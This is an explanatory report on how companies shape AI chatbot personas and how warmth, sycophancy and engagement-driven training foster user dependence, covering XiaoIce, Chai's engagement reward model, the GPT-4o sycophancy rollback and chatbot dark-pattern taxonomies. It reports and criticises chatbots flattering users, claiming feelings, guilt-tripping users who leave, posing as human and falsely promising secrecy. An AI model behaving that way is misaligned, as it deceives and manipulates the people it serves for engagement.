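# How commercial AI personas affect user dependence and belief

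## What is an AI persona, and how does a company make one?

An AI persona is the stable set of traits, tone and self-description that a company gives an AI product. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini each have one, as does Replika, an app that its maker sells as a friend or romantic partner. These products run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore reply to almost any message. The persona affects how warm the reply is, how readily it agrees with the user, whether it mentions feelings, and what the product calls itself and says it is.

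Persona differs from capability. A company can make the same model brisk or affectionate without changing how well it translates Portuguese. Persona also differs from the interface, meaning the text box and the buttons around it, though a voice or an on-screen cartoon face belongs to both. Some researchers use the word more broadly. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, count a chatbot's values and preferences as part of its persona, along with its tone.

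Two personas can give the same advice in different ways. Suppose a user writes, "I didn't get the job. Should I email them and ask why?" A plain persona might reply, "Yes. Keep it short, thank them for their time, and ask for one thing you could improve. Some employers won't answer." A warm persona might reply, "Oh no, I'm so sorry. I was really hoping this was the one! Yes, do email them. Keep it short, thank them for their time, and ask for one thing you could improve. Some employers won't answer, and that's no reflection on you. Tell me the minute you hear back, okay? I'll be thinking of you." The warm version adds sympathy, which may well help the user. It also adds a claim to have hoped the user would get the job, a promise to think of the user, and a request to come back. These are harder to defend, since a language model does not wait for news between messages.

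### Where a company sets the persona

An AI product's persona, including any warmth, develops over several stages, starting with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, both real and fictional, because predicting a novel or a forum thread requires it. They argue that later training selects one of these characters, the helpful assistant, and refines it. All three work at Anthropic, and they are unsure how complete their account is. It would explain why products show human mannerisms that nobody asked for. For example, a Claude model that ran a vending business wrote to a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

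Researchers can isolate a pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to a trait, then strengthen or weaken the trait by adding or subtracting the pattern. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that patterns taken from early in pretraining still steered the finished model, and that later training mostly strengthened or weakened traits. This leaves a company considerable control, because users mostly notice how strongly a trait shows. For emotional language, Marks and colleagues list four options: train the model to deny having emotions, train for whichever emotional style users like best, interfere as little as possible, or train the model to give a stock answer. They do not know which is best. Companies have an obvious commercial incentive to train for the style users like best.

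After pretraining, the company adjusts the model towards the replies it wants, a stage called post-training. One method is to supply examples. For *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers wrote a constitution of 35 articles on matters such as honesty, relationships and wellbeing, then trained models on replies that expressed those articles and cited them by number. They gave the models no other instructions, so the persona had to come from the replies alone. Another method is preference training, in which people, or a model of their judgments, rate replies and the company adjusts the model towards the highly rated ones. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) points out that this training typically rewards approval in brief, isolated exchanges, while people use the products for far longer.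 It can therefore favour replies that please people at first but would annoy or harm them with repetition. These methods are inexact, and Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes the company's shaping of its models' character as "more of an art than a science".

Written guidelines tell the people who shape a persona what to aim for, and some companies publish them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how one such document separates hard rules, which users cannot override, from defaults, which they can. Tone is one of the loosest defaults and can change as a conversation does. Truthfulness is a firmer default that should change only when someone explicitly asks. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully meet the Model Spec. The Model Spec also covers only the model, and not memory or users' custom instructions, so even a reader who knows it well would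 not know exactly how the product talks.

A company can shape a persona much more cheaply with a system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model before the user's first message. Even a company that rents its model from another can write its own. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes a chatbot called "Day" that was made largely in this way. The prompt told Day to keep a consistent character, refer to past conversations, use casual, friend-like language, show curiosity about the user's life, and present itself as human. Day also showed humanlike habits that the prompt didn't ask for, such as mirroring the user's way of writing, as one would expect if models learn these habits in pretraining. However, Ghosh and colleagues cite evidence that a prompted persona drifts markedly within about eight turns of conversation.

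A company also shapes a persona through what the user sees and hears around the words. The experiment in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) independently varied the picture (a human photograph or a computer), the name (a human name or "bot#156") and the tone (chatty or procedural). A voice adds similar cues through its accent, apparent gender and tempo. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) groups reply speed, message length and emojis as one set of humanlike features, and warmth and emotional language as another. Luria (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design*, adds the animation that makes a chatbot appear to type or pause in thought. This animation is there for the user, since the software does not need to pause in that way.

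Memory can make a persona seem more like an acquaintance. The company's software stores details from earlier chats and feeds them back to the model, which can then ask about an interview the user mentioned. Finally, the company may let users make some of the choices. ChatGPT has offered a menu of personalities since the release of GPT-5 in 2025, and Character.AI lets people talk to personas modelled on real or fictional figures, such as William Shakespeare. *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives users finer control. It has eight sliders, each with five settings, for traits the designers chose, such as vibrancy and subservience. The software writes the user's settings into the prompt with every message.

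### Why people respond socially to machines

A name or a turn of phrase can affect users so much because people respond socially to machines, even when they know they are talking to one. Evidence of this predates language models. In *ELIZA*, Joseph Weizenbaum (1966) described a program he had built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that held typed conversations by matching templates. It scanned each sentence for a keyword and rearranged the rest. Given "I am very unhappy these days", a rule could take whatever followed "I am" and return "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" The rule would have worked equally well on nonsense. Weizenbaum kept the rules in a script separate from the program. The script was something like a persona layer, since changing it produced a different conversational partner.

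Weizenbaum's best-known script for ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist using Carl Rogers's method of reflecting patients' statements back to them. He chose the role because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a purpose. Weizenbaum argued that the speaker supplies the sense of being understood. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* reports that users kept confiding in ELIZA after he had explained how it worked, and that his secretary, who had watched him build it for months, insisted that he leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

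In the 1990s Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, at Stanford University, led a series of experiments on the same tendency. In one, from 1994, a desktop computer taught students some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. Students who then rated it on the same machine gave it an average of 5.6 out of 10, while those who rated it on an identical machine in another room gave it 4.5, as though the first group were being polite to the computer. Each group had only ten people.

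A later experiment comes closer to the design of a persona. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (1995), Nass, Moon and colleagues had 48 people work on a problem with a computer that gave the same information in one of two styles, either confident assertions and commands or hesitant questions and suggestions. People recognised the first style as dominant and the second as submissive, and on average they rated the two machines as equally competent. But those whose personality matched the computer's rated it more competent and were more pleased with their own performance. So style alone changed how capable the machine seemed to a given user. *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) then found that people who expected to be evaluated jointly with a computer moved their answers closer to its suggestions. The paper stresses that users behave this way while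 knowing that the machine does not warrant it.

Later evidence weighs against Nass and Reeves's view that the response is automatic and universal. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people and found no difference between the groups, which both rated the computer 5.7. CASA stands for "computers are social actors", the name of the Stanford theory. Heyselaar suggests that the effect occurs with new technology and wears off, though she acknowledges that participants may have been polite to both computers because people today assume that all computers are connected.

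That experiment does not show that people will soon stop responding socially to chatbots, because the experimenters had deliberately removed social cues from the desktop computer, which called itself "this computer" and never "I". Companies add such cues to their chatbots. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 244 people labelled pictures with a chatbot that began to make mistakes and then apologised. People offered it more comfort when it had a human identity, used emotional language or added emoticons. This was one short task, so it cannot show whether the response would fade over months. It does suggest that the cues, which companies control, matter more than the presence of a computer.

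### Some terms

Anthropomorphism is a user's attribution of human qualities to a machine. People can respond socially to a machine without anthropomorphizing it, as when someone thanks a chatbot out of habit while believing that nobody is there. In one standard account, the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues trace anthropomorphism to people's ready knowledge of how humans behave, their wish for company, and their wish to make sense of what a thing is doing. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026) matches design features to each of these causes. For example, it links humanlike personas to the knowledge of how humans behave, and supportive companionship to the wish for company.

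A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond, such as a viewer may feel with a television presenter who does not know that the viewer exists. Researchers now apply the term to chatbots, although it fits imperfectly because a chatbot replies to the user. Relationship-seeking is AI behaviour aimed at building such a bond through claimed feelings, self-disclosure or shows of personal investment. The warm reply about the job contains several examples.

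Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users even when this makes the answer less accurate or the advice worse. A chatbot can be warm without being sycophantic, for example by kindly telling a user that a plan is bad. Emotional dependence means needing the chatbot for comfort and feeling distress without it. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Engagement is how much a person uses a product, measured in messages, minutes or days. It differs from emotional dependence because a person may use a chatbot all day for work and not miss it at the weekend.

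A dark pattern is a design choice that leads users to act against their own interests or intentions, to the company's benefit. The familiar cases are visual, such as a cancel button that is hard to find. Luria argues that in chatbots the deception is in the humanlike replies themselves, which makes it harder to identify.

### General assistants and companion apps

A general assistant is a chatbot sold for many tasks, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A companion app, such as Replika, is sold for friendship, romance or emotional support. Users do not keep to this distinction. Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 UK adults before a trial of warmer and cooler chatbots, and 33% said they had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous twelve months, including 4% who did so daily. Of that 33%, 68% had used general-purpose products and only 5% had used products designed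 for companionship. Heavy users of AI were far more likely than others to have sought such support, so many people probably turn to the tool they already use. On these figures, a study or law that covered only companion apps would miss most of the companionship people seek from AI.

General assistants and companion apps have been converging. A general assistant can now have a voice, a memory and a choice of personalities, features that once set companion apps apart. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Another language model assigned those scores, so the exact rate is somewhat uncertain.

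## Why do companies choose the personalities they choose?

Companies have commercial reasons to make chatbots warmer and more relationship-seeking, and some reasons not to. A persona has to suit the product's tasks and avoid embarrassing the company. It also affects whether people come back, and nearly every way of making money from a chatbot depends on repeat use.

### How chatbots make money

Many general assistants and companion apps have a free version and a paid subscription. Subscribers pay the same each month however many messages they send, and each message uses computing power the company must pay for, so subscriptions reward renewals more than long conversations. People renew because a product is useful, but also because they would miss it, and the company earns the same in both cases.

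A company that sells advertising profits more directly from long and frequent use, because it can show more advertisements to people who stay longer. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. People who confide in a chatbot also reveal a good deal about what they might buy, so a persona that encourages them to confide could be worth more to advertisers.

In-app purchases are separate payments for extras, such as clothes for a companion's on-screen character or more intimate conversation. They give companies a reason to choose a persona that makes people want the extras. Replika at one point began charging for erotic messages. For their New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) spoke to a former OpenAI safety researcher who had followed the change. He recalled distraught users writing on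 forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and anxiety. Some of them seem to have already depended on the relationship when the company began charging for part of it.

Message limits let people chat for free up to a point, after which they must wait or pay. Companies therefore benefit when conversations are hard to leave at the limit. A brisk persona that answers a question in one reply will seldom bring users to the limit, but one that is halfway through a story or a confession may well do so.

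A company may also want more users long before it makes a profit from them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe OpenAI as under great pressure to justify a $500 billion valuation by continually increasing the number of people who used and paid for ChatGPT. Investors watch popularity closely, although it doesn't guarantee survival, as Character.AI's bankruptcy shows. Regulators watch it too, and the US Federal Trade Commission has asked several companies how they make money from engagement.

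A company can end up with a manipulative persona without anyone there wanting one, just by measuring how much people use each version of its product and keeping the versions they use most.

### How engagement became a training target

Microsoft launched the chatbot XiaoIce in China in May 2014, well before ChatGPT, as a companion with which people would form long-term emotional connections. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) report that it had reached 660 million users in five countries. They measured its success by conversation turns per session, the average number of exchanges between the chatbot and a user in one sitting. XiaoIce averaged 23, which they say is higher than the average for other chatbots or for conversations between people.

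The designers treated a chat as a series of decisions. At each turn, the software assessed the conversation, chose a reply or a skill such as comforting the user or recommending a song, and received a reward based on the user's response. The designers sought the way of choosing that would maximize the expected number of turns. The software therefore had to balance topics that had already engaged a user against new ones that might engage them more.

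Data guided the choice of persona too. For the version on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, Microsoft's team collected the conversations of millions of people and labelled each person's persona as "desired" or not, depending on whether they swore, bullied or made inappropriate requests. Most of those with a desired persona were young women, so Microsoft made XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl who was reliable, sympathetic, affectionate and funny. In a sample conversation, a user asks whether XiaoIce is human, and it answers that he will find out by chatting more. Seven weeks later he remarks on how fast it replies, and XiaoIce answers, "For you, I'd like to do everything." Zhou and colleagues present the exchange as a success because within another two weeks XiaoIce had become his preferred choice whenever he needed to talk.

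Zhou and colleagues also saw that a chatbot could inflate the measure. A reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" keeps a conversation going for another turn, but people soon tire of a chatbot that does this. A useful skill shortens today's conversation by finishing the task and gives the user a reason to return. The researchers therefore averaged the measure over one to six months, so that tricks that drove people away would lower the score.

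Averaging turns per session over months helps companies avoid boring people, but doesn't stop them from keeping people too long. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) reports that the longest single session in China ran to 7,151 turns over more than 29 hours, and treats long sessions as evidence of XiaoIce's value in users' daily lives. But a session that long could equally be a sign that something is wrong, and a company can't tell which from the number of turns.

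XiaoIce's developers pursued engagement through a system with many hand-built parts. Chai Research, which runs an app of chatbots designed to act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, pursued engagement more simply, using language models. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with an open model of six billion parameters and trained it further on novels, because ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. They then trained a second, much smaller model, called a reward model, to predict whether a reply would engage the user.

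Reward models are usually trained on thousands of replies rated by people, but Chai took its labels from users' behavior. A reply counted as engaging if the user kept talking after it, but not if it was among the last in the conversation. A second kind of label marked a reply as a failure if the user pressed the app's retry button to get a different one. The live chatbot drafted four replies to each message and showed the user the one with the highest predicted engagement.

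Chai tested the method by randomly assigning users to chatbots with and without a reward model, a procedure that companies call an A/B test. One test followed groups of new users for thirty days. These are the changes relative to a chatbot with no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
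| The user will not press retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have margins of error of about ±4.5 percentage points, so the difference between the last two is uncertain, but the first two clearly differ. Surprisingly, the model that lengthened conversations the most had the smallest effect on retention, while the one that avoided replies people disliked barely lengthened conversations but kept about twice as many extra users. This supports the XiaoIce team's view that long conversations and lasting use are different things.

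Chai's paper is unpolished, with the letter X in place of some results. The gains it reports are relative, so they do not show how many people stayed in all. The experiments measured only what users did, not whether the winning replies were wittier, kinder or needier, or whether the people who stayed were better off.

### How a needy reply can win

A small example with invented numbers shows how such a system could favour neediness. Suppose a user writes, "That's the cover letter done. Off to bed!", and the model drafts two replies. The plain one reads, "Well done. Sleep well, and good luck with the application." The needy one reads, "Already? I was enjoying this. Promise you'll come back tomorrow and tell me everything?" One reward model gives the plain reply 8 out of 10 for quality and the needy one 7. Another predicts that the user has a 50% chance of returning tomorrow after the plain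 reply and a 60% chance after the needy one. The company combines the two predictions:

score = quality + *w* × chance of return

Here *w* is the weight that the company puts on return visits.

| Weight (*w*) | Plain reply | Needy reply | Reply sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 7.0 | Plain |
| 5 | 10.5 | 10.0 | Plain |
| 10 | 13.0 | 13.0 | Tie |
| 20 | 18.0 | 19.0 | Needy |

The needy reply loses one point of quality but raises the chance of return by 0.1, so it scores higher whenever *w* exceeds 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10. Nobody at the company has told the chatbot to sound hurt when people leave. The model only has to draft such a reply occasionally, as one might expect of a model trained on many novels, and the scoring will favor it if *w* is above 10.

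Chai used its scores to choose among finished drafts, but a company can also use such scores in preference training, so that the model writes more replies like the highest-scoring ones. A company can also increase the relative influence of return visits by accident. If adding new signals halves the influence of the quality score, the effect is the same as doubling *w*, the weight on return visits.

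### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar accident in 2025, although the signal it added was user approval rather than return visits. On 24 and 25 April, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

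OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The GPT‑4o update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's replies. This signal was reasonable in itself, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer agreement, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. OpenAI's shorter post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

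The update generally scored well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who talk to each new OpenAI model before release reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not check for it. The company released the update despite the staff's concerns, and later called that decision wrong.

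By Sunday 27 April the model's flattery was clearly a problem, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce it. The company began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about a day later. It promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and report details missing from the post-mortems. Engineers had made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful. A version known internally as HH won in A/B tests. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user, and three employees said the team had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. This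 is hard to square with OpenAI's statement that its testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, unless the discussion took place outside the formal tests.

The two accounts suggest that approval from users shaped the training, while daily return rates helped HH win among the finished candidates. Neither account gives evidence that OpenAI trained GPT-4o directly to bring people back, which Chai had done with its reward model. But choosing between whole models by how often people return works much like choosing between two replies on the same basis. It favours whatever brings people back, and the staff making the choice may not know what that is.

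Restoring the old version did not entirely solve the problem. OpenAI reverted to a version from late March that was also sycophantic, as chief executive Sam Altman implied when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. That version had also brought gains in mathematics and coding that the company did not want to lose, so people went on using a flattering model for months.

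In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. GPT-5 was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI later withdrew GPT-4o. Its researchers had suggested months earlier that ChatGPT nudge people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study behind the idea was too small, and that the company adopted it only after reports of serious harm had appeared.

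### The personalities now on sale

After the April update, OpenAI argued that no single default could suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week, and it promised a choice of personalities. It now offers seven: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. According to OpenAI's help page, the choice changes how ChatGPT communicates but not what it can do or which safety rules apply.

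The page shows how each personality might answer the same messages. In one example, a user asks whether they are overthinking an unanswered text. Efficient replies, "You are assuming intent from silence", and adds that an hour without a reply is not unusual. Friendly answers, "Probably. But that's not a moral failing", and suggests that the other person may have got busy. Cynical says that people ghost their own laundry for longer than that. All three give roughly the same advice, but Friendly does more to reassure the user.

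ChatGPT also has separate settings for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headings and lists, each of which can be set to More, Default or Less. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, a help page current in December 2026, describes warmer replies as sincere, kind and friendly, and less warm ones as neutral in tone but just as long and complete. For a request for interview tips, the warmer sample begins "You've got this", while the cooler one starts with company research and practised answers. ChatGPT does not claim to have missed the user or ask them to come back in any sample reply on either page. The menus therefore offer warmth without the most obvious relationship-seeking, though a company's chosen samples cannot show how a product behaves over a long conversation.

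Personality menus can affect even people who never open them. OpenAI used to offer a "Nerdy" personality and trained its models with a reward for playful, nerdy language, which unintentionally favoured metaphors about goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of their mentions of goblins. As these mentions became more common under Nerdy during training, they increased at nearly the same relative rate in replies without it. OpenAI then reused some of these replies as training examples, which strengthened the pattern. It retired Nerdy in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and had learned the pattern.

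The goblin case shows that rewarding one persona in a commercial product can change others in ways nobody intended. Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to find with a word search. But if a company rewarded a companion persona for clinging to its users, some of that behavior might spread to its general assistant, and it would be much harder to count than goblins.

Other companies sell a mix of tones and characters. In early 2026, Amazon introduced styles for its voice assistant Alexa+, including Brief, Chill and Sweet, which resemble ChatGPT's presets. Meta lets people create AI characters and share them on Instagram. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went furthest towards selling a relationship when it added animated companions to its Grok app in July 2025. The best known is Ani, a flirtatious anime-style character. The app scored the user's relationship with Ani and unlocked more intimate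 behaviour as the score rose, which gave people a reason to keep talking that was largely separate from the replies themselves.

### What companies' guidelines say about engagement and reliance

OpenAI and Anthropic both reject engagement for its own sake in the guidelines they publish for their models. In March 2026 OpenAI described a commitment in its Model Spec to optimise replies for the user's benefit and "not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". This wording allows OpenAI to pursue time-on-site that benefits the user, and lets the company judge which time does. It also does not specify how much weight OpenAI should give to users returning daily when it chooses between finished models, a factor that appears to have mattered in such a choice in April 2025.

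OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company has reorganised its latest Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Human agency is the most relevant to dependence, because OpenAI wants its models to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A chatbot that encouraged a lonely user to talk to nobody else would fail that standard.

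The same revision dropped most of the detailed style rules, as Constantin (2026) also noted in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Broad values may guide a capable model better than a list of rules about tone, but they make its replies harder for outsiders to check, because it is easier to spot a broken rule than too little care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions change by change and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

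The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution addresses reliance more directly, accepting it when the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code, for instance, may not want to learn to write it. If a user relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. The constitution says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend adds something to their lives and not because they feel compelled. This test is sensible but hard to apply, since a person who is becoming dependent may sincerely endorse the relationship at the time.

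Both documents set out aims, and the companies need ways to measure whether their products meet them. When OpenAI explained the April update, it admitted that its pre-release checks did not yet include its research on emotional reliance. By October 2025 it had developed a benchmark for emotional reliance, which it reported in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). With this benchmark, the company can catch a model that encourages emotional reliance before launch, if it gives the result enough weight against good engagement figures.

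A company can also set firmer rules for some users than for others. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that is not allowed to suggest it has personal feelings for the user. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that this proves the company can switch off harmful features and chooses to leave them on for adults. He is right that OpenAI can choose whether its rules let ChatGPT claim feelings. But its choice for adults need not be cynical, because companies often let adults have things that they withhold from children.

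### The companies' case

Companies can reply that they offer warmth because people ask for it. The complaints about GPT-5 are good evidence of this, since OpenAI had made the model safer and some customers wanted the old manner back. Warmth can also be part of good help. A frightened person may take in advice better when it is given kindly, and someone who finds a chatbot pleasant may ask it a question they would be embarrassed to ask a doctor. OpenAI's staff were already arguing in 2020 about whether Replika should use the company's models. Some thought it too risky for vulnerable people, while others thought adults should be free to do as they wished.

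Companies also defend return visits as a measure of quality. A spokesperson for OpenAI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether people return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Return visits often do show this. Suppose that in the invented example the model had drafted a third reply: "Well done. If you get an interview, send me the job advert and we can practise the questions." This reply scores 8.5 for quality and has a 58% chance of return. It beats the plain reply at every weight, and the needy reply overtakes it only when *w* exceeds 75. A company whose model can draft such replies can weight return visits heavily without selecting the needy reply. The risk of selecting it is greatest when the model has nothing more useful to offer, as may often be the case late at night with someone who simply wants company.

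Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid manipulation, because it can drive customers away. The XiaoIce team expected gimmicks to lose users over time, and Chai kept more users by avoiding replies they disliked than by prolonging conversations. OpenAI's most vocal users turned against the flattering GPT-4o within days. ChatGPT had told one user, who was asking mockingly, that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business.

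This protects people only from manipulation they notice and dislike. The users in OpenAI's A/B test preferred the flattering version and returned to it more often, so the loudest critics may not have been typical. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe people whose mental health deteriorated as they returned to the sycophantic versions every day for many hours at a time, and who would have counted as successes in a company's retention figures.

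## When does a persona become a dark pattern?

A company that chooses personas by how well they retain users can end up with a dark pattern. Harry Brignull, an interface designer, coined the term in 2010. *Why is the User Interface a Dark Pattern?* (2024) quotes his definition of dark patterns as "tricks used in websites and apps" that make people do things they did not mean to, such as buying or signing up for something. A typical example is a pre-ticked box that adds insurance to the price of a flight.

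Personas fit this definition less well. Someone who stays up an extra hour because a chatbot sounded sad to see them go chose to type every message, and the app didn't hide the exit. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), a survey of 11,000 shopping websites, uses the term more broadly, for interface design that adversely influences people and their decisions. That definition covers the chatbot's behavior but doesn't specify which influences are adverse.

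Arunesh Mathur, who led that survey, and two colleagues listed six attributes of dark patterns in a 2021 paper, *What Makes a Dark Pattern... Dark?* Four concern the user's choices: a design may make one option harder than another, take options away, treat some users worse than others, or conceal how it steers people. The other two concern information, which a design may falsify or hide. A chatbot that answers a goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!" makes leaving harder than staying, because going feels like disappointing someone, and it encourages a false belief that the chatbot has needs. Mathur and colleagues also consider what a design harms, such as the user's welfare or autonomy, because a design can have one of these attributes and do no harm. For example, most people welcome a website asking them to confirm before it deletes their photographs, even though this makes deletion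 harder.

*A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) notes that some dark patterns deceive people while others manipulate them. A persona can manipulate even a user who has no false beliefs about it, because people respond socially to chatbots they know are machines. The paper also discusses borderline cases, or "gray patterns", which probably include much of persona design.

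Lawyers define "dark pattern" more narrowly than design researchers do. According to *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, legal definitions focus on unfair or deceptive commercial practices that induce people to give up something of value, such as money or data. Design researchers also include psychological harms that build up gradually, some of which consumer protection law may not cover. Someone on a free plan who loses sleep because a chatbot keeps urging them to stay might have encountered a dark pattern as design researchers define it, but have no legal complaint.

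### Old tricks in new products

Joshi and colleagues collected hundreds of dark patterns from earlier research on websites, games, robots and other technology. They kept those that could apply to chatbots and looked for examples in current products. Their taxonomy, published in May 2026, has 37 patterns in five groups.

| Group | Number of patterns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and memory exploitation | 9 | A chatbot promises to keep a secret that company staff can read |
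| Informationally misleading design | 8 | Replika advertises "a companion that truly cares" |
| User autonomy compromised for engagement | 4 | A reply ends with a teaser for the next one |
| False social and emotional connection | 7 | A chatbot implies that a departing user is neglecting it |
| Incentivized and coercive monetization | 9 | An app sends a blurred romantic picture that only subscribers can open |

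Many of these patterns, such as accounts that are hard to delete, don't depend on a persona, but a persona can make them worse. When the researchers told Meta's chatbot that they wanted to share a secret, it replied "spill the tea", and when they asked it to promise not to tell, it answered "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul". Most chatbot companies store conversations, and their staff may read some of them, so the chatty persona was falsely promising secrecy. In the case of the blurred picture, which comes from a complaint against Replika, the chatbot told a user who could not open it that maybe someday "we'll upgrade to the pro version together", as though a purchase were a step in the relationship.

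The report also has examples from general assistants. ChatGPT sometimes suggests a break after a long session, but Joshi and colleagues point out that the button to continue is large and black, while the option to stop is small, plain text reading "This was helpful". So a feature that OpenAI added to protect heavy users also nudges them to keep chatting.

Other examples are weaker. The researchers asked ChatGPT and Claude about furniture for a particular style of room, and both asked for the room's dimensions. The researchers class this as "Privacy Zuckering", which means getting people to share more than they intended, but the dimensions help a chatbot recommend furniture that fits. The taxonomy also includes hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with confidence, though companies seldom gain from these.

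Joshi and colleagues accept that many of their patterns are harmless alone, and that users want some of them. They worry more about combinations, such as when a user seeks attachment and the company uses that attachment to sell things. They name three patterns as dark on their own: playing on users' emotions, targeting users when they are vulnerable, and sneaky purchases. They have no evidence that any chatbot company times its appeals to moments of vulnerability. Their taxonomy is most useful as a list of things to look for, since it does not measure how common or harmful the patterns are.

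### Patterns that exploit relationships

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that the most potent dark patterns may be those that exploit the unspoken rules of personal relationships. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes seven such patterns and defines them as designs that exploit people's impulse to build and tend relationships, so that users act in the product's interests and not their own.

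| Pattern | Social habit it exploits | How it could earn money |
|---|---|---|
| Baiting users into arguments | The wish to make up after a quarrel and to answer false accusations | The quarrel uses up the free messages |
| Isolating users from other people | The wish for closeness and security | Users come to depend on the chatbot and pay for access |
| Manufacturing intimacy | The habit of growing closer by sharing confidences | Attached users subscribe, and their confidences help to target advertising |
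| Endlessly coaxing users to continue | The habit of answering when spoken to | Users see more advertisements or reach a message limit |
| Soliciting care | Empathy and generosity | Users buy virtual gifts or pay to comfort the chatbot |
| Excessive validation | The wish to feel understood and reassured | Users subscribe for the praise |
| Gaslighting, or making users doubt their own judgment | Trust in authority and in people close to them | Users pay for advice they no longer trust themselves to do without |

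These habits are hard to switch off because they are normally useful. In a human friendship, one person risks telling another something private, the other responds kindly, and both feel closer. Manufactured intimacy can closely copy this process. Hiniker and colleagues found chatbots supplying both steps themselves. A chatbot would treat an ordinary remark as a brave confession, sometimes describing itself as blushing, and then thank the user for trusting it. The user could feel closer to the chatbot without having confided anything.

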